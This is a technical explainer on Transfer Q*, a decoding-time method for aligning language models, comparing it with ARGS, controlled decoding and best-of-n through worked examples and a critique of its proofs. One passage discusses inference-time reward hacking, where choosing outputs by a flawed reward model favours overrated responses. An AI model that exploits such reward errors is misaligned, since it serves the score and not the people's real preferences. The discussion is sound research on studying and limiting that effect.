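# Transfer Q*: aligning a language model during decoding with an estimated optimal value function

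## Choosing tokens by expected reward: ARGS, controlled decoding and best-of-n

Transfer Q* steers a large language model toward a chosen goal while the model generates text, without changing its weights. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues introduced the method in *Transfer Q⋆*, a 2024 NeurIPS paper. Researchers call this general approach inference-time alignment, or alignment via decoding, and several earlier methods used it to address the same problem.

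A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. Given a prompt and any text generated so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A decoding procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the procedure picks a special end-of-sequence token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

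Developers usually train such a model first on a large amount of text and then on examples of good responses. The second stage is called supervised fine-tuning, and it produces the reference model. Below, π_sft(z|s) is the probability that the reference model assigns to token z after text s, and ρ_sft(y|x) is the probability it assigns to a whole response y to prompt x.

A reward model adds information about what people prefer. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person liked better, and training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss

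−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred response's score pulls ahead. It involves complete responses only, a detail that causes trouble later.

There are two standard ways to align a model by training, and Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, give a compact account of both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the language model's weights to raise the expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The penalty uses the KL divergence. For two distributions p and q, KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over responses y drawn from p. It is zero when the two agree and grows as p favours responses that q makes rare. RLHF maximises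 E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(ρ‖ρ_sft), and the exact solution is

ρ(y|x) = ρ_sft(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from this solution and solves it for the reward, which gives r = β·log(ρ/ρ_sft) + β·log Z(x). Putting that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss makes Z(x) cancel, since both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is an ordinary supervised loss on the language model's own probabilities, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

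Both routes change the model's weights, which takes a lot of computing power and must be done again when the preferences change. Anyone who can see a model's output probabilities but not its parameters can't use either route. Researchers are therefore interested in keeping the weights fixed and changing how tokens are chosen.

### Decoding as a sequence of decisions

Chakraborty and colleagues describe decoding as a Markov decision process, the standard formal setting for reinforcement learning. The state s is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token z. The next state is s with z appended, so transitions are deterministic. The reward is zero at every step until the end-of-sequence token, when the reward model scores the finished response.

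A rule for choosing tokens is a policy, π. Its Q-value is the expected final reward if token z comes next and π picks everything after it:

Q^π(s,z) = E[ r(x,y) | s, then z, then tokens from π ].

Q*(s,z) is the largest expected reward that any policy can achieve after appending z to s. Since appending a token is deterministic and only the finished response receives a reward, Q*(s,z) equals the highest reward that any completion can get from that point.

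Always taking the token with the highest Q* would maximise the reward model's score. It could also produce very strange text, because nothing ties the result to fluent language. So the usual formulation adds a penalty at each step. It seeks the next-token distribution that maximises the expected Q-value minus α times the KL divergence from π_sft. The solution is a tilted version of the reference model:

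π(z|s) = π_sft(z|s)·exp(Q(s,z)/α) / C(s),

with C(s) again a normalising constant. The proof is short. A little rearranging turns the objective into α·log C(s) minus α times the KL divergence between π and the tilted distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the tilted distribution is the unique best choice.

Suppose the reference model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their Q-values are 1 and 2. With α = 1, the tilted probabilities are about 0.60 and 0.40. Lowering α to 0.5 steers more strongly toward the token with the higher Q-value, and the probabilities become about 0.35 and 0.65.

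All this requires Q*, which nobody can supply. Computing it directly would mean scoring every possible ending, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10^45 ways to write the next ten tokens alone. Estimating it from samples requires endings written by the optimal policy, which is what the calculation was meant to find. Similarly, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that drawing even one token exactly from the RLHF solution's distribution requires a sum over every continuation of the text. Practical methods therefore use a substitute for Q*, and they differ mainly in which substitute they use.

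### ARGS: the reward model's score for unfinished text

The simplest substitute is the reward model itself. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS* (the name abbreviates "Alignment as Reward-Guided Search"), take the k most probable next tokens, append each in turn to the text so far, and compute

score(z) = LM(z|s) + w·r([s,z]),

where LM(z|s) is the language model's own score for the token and w is a weight. The greedy version keeps the token with the highest total. The stochastic version samples among the k candidates with probabilities proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is a temperature. If LM is the log-probability and τ is 1, this is the tilting rule restricted to k tokens, with r([s,z]) where Q should be and w where 1/α should be.

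Each step takes one call to the language model and k calls to the reward model. In the main experiment, Khanov and colleagues used k = 10 and w = 1.5 with LLaMA-7B, on a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding. Some gain was to be expected, because the same reward model guided the decoding and scored the responses, but GPT-4 also rated the ARGS response at least as good as the greedy one in 64.33% of comparisons. Average reward rose with w up to a point, then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a heavy weight favours short-term reward at the expense of the response as a whole.

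The weakness of ARGS is that it scores unfinished responses with a reward model trained on finished ones. An answer that opens by restating the question would be poor if it stopped there, but it may still become the best available answer. Rashid and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on complete responses may assign any values to partial ones, because the loss does not depend on those values. In their example, the reward model gives every unfinished text a score of zero, so ARGS would follow the reference model exactly until the last token.

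The theorem shows that the loss permits this behavior, but not that real reward models behave this way. The gains from ARGS suggest that scores for fragments carry some information, though how much is left to chance because training does not optimize those scores.

To fix this, the 2024 paper proposes training the reward model on fragments too, giving each fragment the label of the response it came from. A year later, much the same team showed a flaw in this method. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) construct a dataset in which the best response shares its opening with two losing responses. That opening wins only one comparison in three, so the trained scorer ranks it below an opening whose best continuation is worse. The scores reflect how often an opening has won rather than how good a response it can lead to.

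### Controlled decoding: the expected reward under the reference model

Controlled decoding (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*) deals with this by scoring unfinished text using the final reward expected if the reference model writes the rest. In the notation above, the score after appending z is Q^π(s,z) with π = π_sft. The paper writes this quantity as V*, but the star does not mean a maximum over policies.

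One could estimate the value by sampling rollouts, meaning completions from the current text to the end of the response. Doing that for every candidate at every step is slow, so Mudgal and colleagues train a separate model, the prefix scorer V_θ, to predict the answer in one call. They offer two training losses. The first, CD-FUDGE, adapts an earlier method called FUDGE. It samples a response y from the reference model, scores it, and pushes the prediction at every prefix toward that one final score:

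½ Σ_t ( V_θ(x, y_≤t) − r(x,y) )².

The second, CD-Q, also uses a squared error but with a different target. The target is the reward at the end of the response and, at every earlier token, the scorer's own average prediction one token further on, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. Information about the reward therefore passes backwards from the end of the response. CD-Q can learn from responses written by another model, but it still needs the reference model's next-token probabilities.

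CD-FUDGE gives every prefix of a response the same target, whether the prefix is good or bad. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, criticise this type of loss because one observed ending is a noisy substitute for an average over all possible endings. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the gradient of the CD-FUDGE loss is right on average, so the noise cancels over enough samples. But they also found its predictions much noisier than CD-Q's when the reward was the length of the response. Neither scorer was especially accurate on human preferences. On held-out pairs of responses, both picked the preferred one about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they had learned from.

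At each step, the tokenwise form of the method samples from a distribution proportional to π_sft(z|s)·exp(λ·V_θ([s,z])), so λ plays the role of 1/α. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, with the true value in place of V_θ, this distribution is the unique optimum of their objective, which trades the expected improvement over the reference model against the KL divergence at that single step. They also prove that stochastic gradient descent on the CD-FUDGE loss converges to the right scorer under certain regularity conditions, including the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which implies that training can settle only at a global minimum. This is not guaranteed for large neural networks in general, so the second result is best read as a check that the loss has the correct target. For CD-Q, they say only that a modified version provably converges.

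Neither theorem involves Q*. The objective assumes that the decoder steers only the current token and that the reference model generates the rest. In practice the decoder steers the later tokens too. Rashid and colleagues (2025) show what can go wrong. Opening A leads with equal probability to a response with a reward of 6 or one with a reward of −6. Opening B always leads to a response with a reward of 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding scores B higher, even though the best response starts with A. Under Q*, A would score 6 and B would score 4.

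The right ranking depends on how the rest of the response is generated. B is the better choice if the reference model writes it, and A is better if the decoder can recognise the bad branch when it arrives. The RLHF solution uses a third criterion, weighting an opening by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's endings, whereas controlled decoding takes the exponential of the average reward. With β = 1, the weights are about 202 for A and 55 for B, so the RLHF solution favours A. It favours B once β rises above roughly 3. Mudgal and colleagues briefly acknowledge the mismatch, noting that their tokenwise formulation is more restrictive than the whole-response problem behind RLHF and DPO.

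Rashid and colleagues conclude that a value function should not depend on the reference model at all, and they propose training a scorer on the best continuation of each prefix, in an attempt to learn Q* directly. This goes further than the example requires, because the ending that an imperfect reward model ranks highest out of 10^45 may well be one it scores incorrectly. Chakraborty and colleagues accept the objection to the reference model but still average over continuations, which they generate with an already aligned model.

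Controlled decoding also has a blockwise form, which samples K continuations of M tokens each from the reference model, rates them with the prefix scorer, and appends the highest-rated one to the text. On helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise control was a good deal better than other methods, while tokenwise control offered little improvement. Shorter blocks generally gave a worse tradeoff between win rate and KL divergence. If a block is long enough to hold a whole response, the scorer rates only complete responses, and the procedure becomes best-of-n.

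### Best-of-n: waiting for the finished response

Best-of-n samples n complete responses from the reference model, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. It needs no substitute for Q*, because the reward model scores only complete responses, the kind of text it was trained on. But it must generate n full responses to return one, and the user sees nothing until all of them are complete. Mudgal and colleagues found that blockwise decoding with 6 samples per block matched best-of-50 when the reward was response length, while best-of-n did better on helpfulness and summaries.

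For years, papers reported the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model as log n − (n−1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be far lower. Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), its value when selection always returns the better output. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that the n samples almost never repeat, which is normal for long responses and moderate n.

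The bound grows slowly, from 1.40 at n = 10 to 3.62 at n = 100 and 5.91 at n = 1,000. Blockwise decoding adds the bound once for each block. With K = 4, a response of 128 tokens in blocks of 32 has a bound of about 2.5, compared with 0.64 for choosing once among four whole responses. Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n beats a fresh sample from the reference model at most n/(n+1) of the time, as judged by the same reward. Ten samples can therefore give a win rate of up to 91%, and more samples can raise it only a little further.

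*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the largest gain in expected reward that any method can achieve for a given KL divergence from the reference model. At the RLHF optimum, the gain equals β times the sum of the KL divergences between the aligned and reference models in both directions. The paper rewrites this expression so that it can be estimated using only samples from the reference model. On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n came close to the limit despite being a crude procedure, while two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short.

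These results treat the reward model's scores as correct. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, so a larger n does no harm. Real reward models make mistakes, and picking the highest-scoring response tends to select one whose reward is overestimated. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. They prove that as n grows, the expected true reward changes direction at most once, so it may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which is too strong, since steady improvement is one of the four cases it allows. The theorem is useful in practice because it means that any peak in the expected true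 reward is the only one.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, say more about where the peak lies. They compare best-of-n with some better policy and bound the shortfall in expected true reward. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the bound is

C/n + ε·√n.

Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses, and C measures how rare the better policy's responses are under the reference model. As n grows, the first term shrinks because the samples are more likely to include a good response, while the second grows because they include more responses that the reward model overrates. With C = 1, the sum is smallest at n ≈ 7 when ε = 0.1 and at n ≈ 34 when ε = 0.01. The calculation leaves out too much to be used for setting n, but it shows that a better reward model makes it worthwhile to draw more samples.

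Huang and colleagues also prove that the shortfall does grow like ε·√n in some cases, so this growth is not just a product of loose bounds. Even at the ideal n, best-of-n can fall short by about ε^(2/3), whereas a better algorithm's shortfall is proportional to ε. Their alternative limits how far any response's probability can rise above its reference value, and its guarantee does not worsen as n grows.

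*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), which shares an author with the earlier paper, revises part of this conclusion a year later. It measures success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen response beats one from the reference model, and measures the reward model's error by how often it gets such comparisons wrong. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The two papers do not contradict each other, because they measure success differently. Win rate counts a slightly worse response and a dangerous one equally, as a single loss. This suits chat quality, where the size of a reward means little. For safety, expected reward seems more relevant, provided that the true reward reflects how bad the worst responses are.

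Too large an n still does harm under either measure. To address this, Sriraman and Block suggest drawing n responses and returning one at random from the top 1/M by score. With M = 10 and n = 100, the method picks at random from the best ten. Extra samples then improve the estimate of where the top tenth begins, without further exploiting the reward model's errors. M still has to be chosen, and they expect plain best-of-n to remain dominant wherever nobody needs to raise n freely.

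## How Transfer Q* scores and picks a token

Transfer Q* uses a reward model for the target reward and a baseline model that is already aligned, usually with DPO. In one setup that Chakraborty and colleagues tested, the reference model is Mistral-7B and the baseline model is Zephyr-7B-α, a DPO-trained version of it. Developers have released many such aligned models, and the method reuses their training. For each candidate token, the baseline model completes the response and the reward model scores it. Transfer Q* takes that score as an estimate of the token's Q*.

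Transfer Q* uses direct transfer when the baseline model was trained on the target reward. If the model was trained on a different reward, the method uses indirect transfer, which has to correct for the difference.

### Direct transfer

Algorithm 1 in the proceedings version repeats the following steps for every token of the response:

1. Given the text so far, s, the baseline model supplies k candidate tokens and their probabilities π_BL(z|s).
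2. For each candidate z, the baseline model writes one rollout τ, from the end of [s,z] to the end of the response.
3. The reward model scores each finished response. This score is the estimate of TQ*(s,z).
4. The decoder computes g(z) = TQ*(s,z)/α + log π_BL(z|s).
5. The decoder appends the candidate with the highest g(z) and starts again from the longer text. The rollouts play no further part.

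The experiments use k = 10 and α = 1, which gave the most diverse and coherent responses in a test of several combinations. The pseudocode doesn't specify whether step 1 draws ten tokens at random or takes the ten most probable. The code is adapted from ARGS, which takes the most probable ones.

The two versions of the paper differ in step 5. In the preprint, Chakraborty and colleagues sample the next token with probability proportional to π_BL(z|s)·exp(TQ*(s,z)/α). The proceedings version derives the same distribution but takes its most probable token. Sampling gives varied responses to the same prompt, whereas if the most probable token is always taken, any variation comes from the rollouts.

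The exact quantity behind step 3 is an average over all the baseline model's completions:

TQ*(s,z) = E[ r([s,z],τ) ], with τ drawn from ρ_BL(·|s,z).

If the baseline model is the exact RLHF solution, its completions after z are the reference model's completions reweighted by exp(r/β). TQ* is then an average reward that favours high-reward completions. It approaches Q* as β shrinks and the best completion dominates, and approaches the reference model's own Q-value as β grows and the weights even out. TQ* can never exceed Q*, because Q* is the maximum of the rewards that TQ* averages.

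The sampling rule is the same as the tokenwise rule of controlled decoding, except that the baseline model replaces the reference model. TQ* is the baseline model's Q-value, and the objective penalizes distance from π_BL. Direct transfer also uses actual rollouts instead of a trained prefix scorer. These differences can change which token scores highest.

### An example with two tokens

Suppose the reference model picks token A or token B with probability 0.5 each. After A, its ending gets reward 1 in 20% of cases and reward 0 otherwise. After B, the reward is always 0.5. The baseline model is the RLHF solution for the same reward with β = 0.25.

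| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q-value under the reference model | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Q* | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probability under the baseline model | 0.613 | 0.387 |
| TQ* | 0.932 | 0.5 |

The baseline figures come from weighting each response by its reference probability times exp(r/0.25). The good ending after A has weight 0.1 × e⁴ ≈ 5.46, the bad one has 0.4, and B has 0.5 × e² ≈ 3.69. A has 0.613 of the total weight, and the good ending has 0.932 of A's weight.

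The best response begins with A, but the reference model's Q-value is higher for B, while TQ* scores A higher. With α = 1, the sampling rule picks A with probability 0.71, compared with 0.43 if the reference model were combined with its own Q-values. The baseline model, which already gives A a higher probability than B, and TQ* contribute about equally to this improvement. Combining TQ* with the reference model's even odds would give A a probability of 0.61.

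The result depends on β because a larger β keeps the baseline model closer to its starting point, which leaves less to transfer. Above β ≈ 0.72, the baseline model produces the good ending after A less than half the time, and TQ* ranks B first, as the reference model does. At β = 1, TQ* for A is 0.40.

In this example, greedy decoding from the baseline model, with no reward model, would also pick A and then the good ending. The example therefore shows why TQ* is a better guide than the reference model's Q-values, but not why anyone should prefer Transfer Q* to the baseline model alone. To show that, the reward term would have to reverse the baseline model's ranking of two tokens, which happens only when the less probable token's TQ* is higher by more than α times the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. With rewards between 0 and 1 and α = 1, the reward term can never promote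 a token over one that is more than e ≈ 2.7 times as probable.

Reward models have no common scale, though, so a value of α that suits one may be far too weak or too strong for another. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), a follow-up that shares an author with the Transfer Q* paper, uses a harmlessness model whose scores run from −36 to 0. It keeps k = 10 and α = 1, and with that α, a gap of 10 points would outweigh a probability ratio of about 22,000.

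### One rollout per candidate

Algorithm 1 replaces the average in TQ* with the reward of a single rollout. In the example, the rollout after A gets a reward of 1 about 93% of the time, which gives A a score of log 0.613 + 1 ≈ 0.51. B scores log 0.387 + 0.5 ≈ −0.45, so the decoder picks A. In the other 7% of cases, the rollout gets a reward of 0, A's score is −0.49, and the decoder picks B because its score is higher. The decoder never revisits a choice, so it can no longer produce the best response.

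Rollout noise affects sampling less than it affects taking the highest score. An unlucky rollout lowers A's probability from 0.72 to 0.49, and the average over both cases is 0.707, compared with 0.710 for the exact TQ*. Sampling still isn't the better rule here, because it picks B 29% of the time even with the exact TQ*, while the other rule always picks the highest-scoring token.

If the decoder ran a second rollout for each candidate and averaged the two rewards, it would pick B only when both rollouts after A failed, which happens about 0.5% of the time. This would double the computation. An implementation could instead generate every rollout greedily, which removes the randomness but scores only one ending for each candidate, and that ending may not be typical.

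With ten candidate tokens, Transfer Q* is also subject to the winner's curse seen in best-of-n. Suppose all ten are equally probable and equally good, and their rollout rewards vary independently around the same mean with a normal distribution. The highest reward will be about 1.5 standard deviations above that mean on average. In best-of-n, the user receives the whole response that got the highest reward, so a lucky draw still benefits them if the reward model scored it correctly. Transfer Q* keeps only the first token of the highest-scoring rollout and must generate a good ending again.

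### Indirect transfer

Now suppose the baseline model was trained on a different reward, r_BL. Its completions are no longer weighted toward endings that score well under the target reward, so a plain average over them estimates the wrong quantity. The method needs ρ_r, the model that RLHF would produce for the target reward.

Both models have the same form. The baseline model is proportional to ρ_sft·exp(r_BL/β), and ρ_r is proportional to ρ_sft·exp(r/β). Dividing one by the other removes the reference model:

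ρ_r(y|x) = ρ_BL(y|x)·exp( (r(x,y) − r_BL(x,y))/β ) · Z_BL(x)/Z_r(x),

where Z_BL and Z_r are the two normalising constants. Nobody has to train ρ_r. The method samples from the baseline model and corrects the average by importance weighting, a standard technique that multiplies each sample by the ratio of its probability under the wanted distribution to its probability under the one that produced it. Here, a completion gets more weight if the target reward rates it higher than the baseline reward does.

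For example, suppose a candidate token, C, has two equally likely completions, and β = 1. The first completion has a target reward of 1 and a baseline reward of 0, and the second has the reverse. Their unnormalised weights are e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, which become 0.881 and 0.119 when divided by their sum. The weighted mean of the target rewards is therefore 0.881, compared with a plain mean of 0.5.

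The DPO formula gives the baseline reward, up to a constant for each prompt, as β·log(ρ_BL/ρ_sft), which can be computed from the two language models without a separate reward model. Substituting this into the weights cancels out the baseline model's preferences. With exact weights and unlimited rollouts, TQ* would therefore be the same whichever baseline model, or even the reference model, wrote the completions. The choice of baseline model affects only how many rollouts a good estimate takes.

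That makes the number of rollouts crucial, and Algorithm 1 again uses one. Its weight is the ratio ρ_r(τ|s,z)/ρ_BL(τ|s,z), which equals

w = exp( (r − r_BL)/β ) / M(s,z),

where M(s,z) is the average of the same exponential over all the baseline model's completions after z. M differs from one candidate to the next. For C it is 1.54. Let D be another candidate, after which the target and baseline rewards are always both 1. For D, M is 1 and TQ* is 1, so D has the higher value. Leave out the two normalisers, and the average weighted reward becomes 1.36 for C and 1 for D, which reverses the order. Dividing both by a constant that depends only on the prompt doesn't help. Yet the appendix of the proceedings version derives only a constant of that kind, Z_r/Z_BL, and the paper's equation for TQ* uses the ratio for whole responses, to which it belongs.

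One could estimate M from the rollouts by dividing each weight by the average weight for that candidate. With a single rollout, however, the weight equals the average, so the result is always 1 and indirect transfer becomes direct transfer. Knowing M exactly would avoid this, but the value estimate from one rollout would still be very noisy. For C, the correct value is 0.881, but the estimate would be either 0 or 1.76, which is higher than any response's reward can be.

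The estimate is noisier when the baseline model rarely produces good completions. If 1% of completions have nearly all the weight, a single rollout gives an estimate near zero 99% of the time and about 100 times the reward the other 1%. This is common when β is small, because a modest difference in reward produces a very large ratio of weights.

Negative rewards can also give a worse response the higher score. Suppose the rollouts for two candidates both have a baseline reward of −2, while their target rewards are −1 and −3. With β = 1 and both normalisers equal to 1, the weights are 2.72 and 0.37, so the weighted rewards are −2.72 and −1.10, and the second candidate wins despite its lower target reward. Averaging over many rollouts would correct this, but a single rollout can't. The problem is realistic because the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a reward model's zero point arbitrary, so its rewards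 can be negative.

The derivation and the algorithm also disagree about what the decoder should stay close to. Equation 17 of the paper, which defines the indirect decoding rule, penalises distance from π_r, the token probabilities that ρ_r implies. Algorithm 1 adds log π_BL instead. The two are related by

π_r(z|s) = π_BL(z|s)·M(s,z) / M(s),

with M(s) the average of M(s,z) over the baseline model's next tokens. So the missing factor is again M. If the baseline model gives C and D equal probability, equation 17 with α = 1 favours C, by 1.31 to 1 once the shared terms are gone. Algorithm 1, even with exact weights, favours D. Staying near π_BL may be reasonable when the baseline model has qualities worth keeping, but it is a different objective.

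It is unclear how Chakraborty and colleagues computed the importance weight in their experiments. The README in their official repository gives separate commands for direct and indirect tasks on HH-RLHF, the dataset from the main ARGS experiment, but does not explain the calculation. The main algorithm of *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* has no importance weights. It maximises one reward while keeping others above set thresholds, and it estimates every Q-value as a plain average over baseline completions, including in experiments where the baseline model was trained for helpfulness and the threshold applied to harmlessness or humour. It also samples the next token, as in the Transfer Q* preprint.

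### The cost of finishing every response

At each step, Transfer Q* writes k rollouts, and each runs to the end of the response. If the response has L tokens, the rollouts start at nearly L tokens long and shrink to nothing, so their average length is about L/2. The total is about

k·L²/2 rollout tokens.

With k = 10 and L = 128, Transfer Q* generates roughly 82,000 tokens to produce a 128-token response. Best-of-n could generate 640 complete responses with the same number of tokens. The equivalent n is k·L/2, so Transfer Q* becomes less efficient relative to best-of-n as responses get longer.

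Chakraborty and colleagues report limits of 128 tokens for the prompt and 2,048 for the continuation in their experiments, and cite ARGS for both. They probably swapped the two numbers, since Khanov and colleagues used 2,048 for the prompt and 128 for the continuation in ARGS. A swap would also help explain how the experiments could run on two Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics cards, because a 2,048-token response would require about 21 million rollout tokens, as many as best-of-10,240.

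Token counts understate how long a user waits for Transfer Q*. The samples in best-of-n are independent, so with enough hardware they can all run at once and take only as long as a single response. Transfer Q* can run its ten rollouts in parallel, but it has to pick a token before it can start the next ten. For L = 128, the wait is at least 64 times as long as for a single response, however much hardware is available.

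ARGS needs much less computation because it scores unfinished responses. Khanov and colleagues calculate that its computation grows as k·m² for a text of m tokens, compared with m² for ordinary decoding, if the models reuse their earlier attention calculations. By the same calculation, the computation for Transfer Q* grows as k·m³. The extra factor of m comes from generating complete responses for the reward model to score.

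Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge in a limitations statement, added for the proceedings version, that the method has a higher time complexity than heuristic approaches such as ARGS because it generates whole responses for each token. To address this, they propose training a small value model like the prefix scorer in controlled decoding.

The remedy is plausible for direct transfer. A developer could train the value model with the CD-FUDGE loss on responses from the baseline model. This would be controlled decoding applied to an aligned model, with the same risk of inaccurate predictions. Indirect transfer would also need the importance weights during training, but at that stage the developer could run many rollouts for each prefix and estimate the normaliser properly.

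Either way, the method would lose some of its appeal, because a value model has to be trained for each target reward, whereas Transfer Q* as published works with a new reward model immediately. The value model might not need retraining for each baseline model, since Mudgal and colleagues found that a prefix scorer trained with one language model still helped when they paired it with another. But a reused scorer would predict the rewards of completions from a different model, and Transfer Q* was designed to remove that kind of mismatch.

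## What the theorem guarantees

Chakraborty and colleagues prove one theorem about Transfer Q*. It applies to direct transfer, and it limits how much reward the method can lose and how far it can move from the reference model. Let ρ* be a distribution over responses with the highest possible expected reward, and let ρ_Alg be the distribution that Transfer Q* produces. Theorem 1 gives a reward bound,

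E_ρ*[r] − E_Alg[r] ≤ β·KL(ρ*‖ρ_sft) − α·h_α,

and, for rewards between 0 and r_max, a divergence bound,

KL(ρ_Alg‖ρ_sft) ≤ (1/β + T/α)·r_max,

where T is the number of tokens in the response. The term h_α measures how much the decoder changes the baseline model's choices. It is the sum of KL(π_Alg‖π_BL) over all the tokens of a response, averaged over the responses that the decoder writes. Since it is never negative, it can only lower the reward bound.

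### The proof

The proof of the reward bound goes by way of the baseline model's own expected reward. The baseline model maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, so ρ* cannot do better on that objective:

E_ρ*[r] − β·KL(ρ*‖ρ_sft) ≤ E_BL[r] − β·KL(ρ_BL‖ρ_sft) ≤ E_BL[r].

The baseline model therefore falls short of the best reward by at most β·KL(ρ*‖ρ_sft).

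The rest of the proof shows that tilting the baseline model recovers some of this. At each token, π_Alg maximises the expected TQ* minus α times the KL divergence from π_BL. Keeping π_BL unchanged would incur no penalty, so the tilted distribution must raise the expected TQ* by at least α·KL(π_Alg‖π_BL). If a decoder tilts the first few tokens and lets the baseline model write the rest, tilting one more token changes the expected reward by exactly the gain in TQ* at that token, because TQ* is the expected reward when the baseline model finishes the response. These gains add up to at least α·h_α.

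The true gain at each token is α times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, the same relation that Monteiro Paes and colleagues found at the RLHF optimum. The theorem's guarantee includes only one direction, so for small tilts it covers about half of the gain.

To bound the divergence, the proof expands log(ρ_Alg/ρ_sft) for a single response. This equals r/β from the baseline model plus TQ*/α for each token, minus the logarithms of the normalising constants. When rewards are non-negative, those logarithms are also non-negative, so the proof drops them and replaces every remaining reward with r_max.

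### The bounds in the two-token example

In the earlier example with tokens A and B, β is 0.25, α is 1 and each response has two steps, counting the ending as one token. With exact TQ* values and sampling at both steps, the results are:

| | Reference model | Baseline model | Transfer Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.35 | 0.765 | 0.836 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
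| Expected reward − 0.25 × KL divergence | 0.35 | 0.564 | 0.556 |

The best reward is 1, and Transfer Q* falls short of it by 0.16. The best response has probability 0.1 under the reference model, so the first term of the reward bound is 0.25 × log 10 ≈ 0.576. Subtracting α·h_α, which is 0.033, gives a bound of 0.54 on the shortfall. Most of the slack comes from the first term, which is well above the baseline model's actual shortfall of 0.24.

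The divergence bound is 4 + 2 = 6, while the actual divergence is 1.12. The bound is useless here because even a model that always wrote the rarest of the three responses would have a divergence of only 2.30.

Long responses make the reward bound much weaker. If there is a single best response, KL(ρ*‖ρ_sft) is minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. If that response has 128 tokens and the reference model assigns each one a probability of 0.5, the divergence is about 89, and with β = 0.1 the first term is 8.9. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no method can fall short of the best reward by more than 1, so this term is informative only if β is below about 0.011.

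The divergence bound also grows with length. For 128 tokens, with the example's other settings, it is 132. Best-of-640 generates about as many tokens as Transfer Q* at that length, but its bound is 5.5 by the formula that Beirami and colleagues analysed, which does not depend on length.

This growth comes from the proof rather than the method. An average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, so the logarithm of each normalising constant is at least the baseline model's expected reward at that point, divided by α. If the proof kept these terms, each token would contribute at most the change in expected reward from one step to the next, divided by α. Those changes add up to the final reward minus the expected reward at the start, which is at most r_max. The bound would then be (1/β + 1/α)·r_max, or 5 in the example, for a response of any length. This argument requires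 exact TQ* values, because the errors in fresh rollouts do not cancel from one token to the next.

### The penalised and unpenalised Q*

Chakraborty and colleagues define the optimal decoder as the reference model tilted by Q*. Q* is the best reward available when the rest of the response is chosen without a KL penalty, but the penalty applies to this decoder at every later token. In the example, with α = 0.25, the decoder would earn a reward of 0.880 at a divergence of 1.443. RLHF with β = 1/6 would earn 0.893 at a slightly smaller divergence of 1.432. The decoder does worse because it chooses A as if the good ending were certain, but then writes the bad ending 7% of the time.

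A Q-value that takes the later penalties into account is

Q_β(s,z) = β·log E_sft[ exp(r/β) | s, z ],

where the average runs over the reference model's completions. It is 0.615 for A and 0.5 for B. Tilting the reference model by exp(Q_β/β) gives A a probability of 0.613, exactly as in the baseline model. This holds for any RLHF solution, so an exactly optimal baseline model already solves the penalised problem token by token, and sampling from it is enough.

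Direct transfer is thus best understood as policy improvement, a standard step in reinforcement learning that computes the Q-values of an existing policy and shifts probability toward better actions. In the table, it raises expected reward and moves the policy further from the reference model. The penalised objective falls slightly because the baseline model had already maximised it.

The part of the proof about tilting doesn't depend on the baseline model being aligned. It would also show that the tokenwise method of Mudgal and colleagues, with exact values, improves on the reference model. Transfer Q* has the advantage of starting from a better model.

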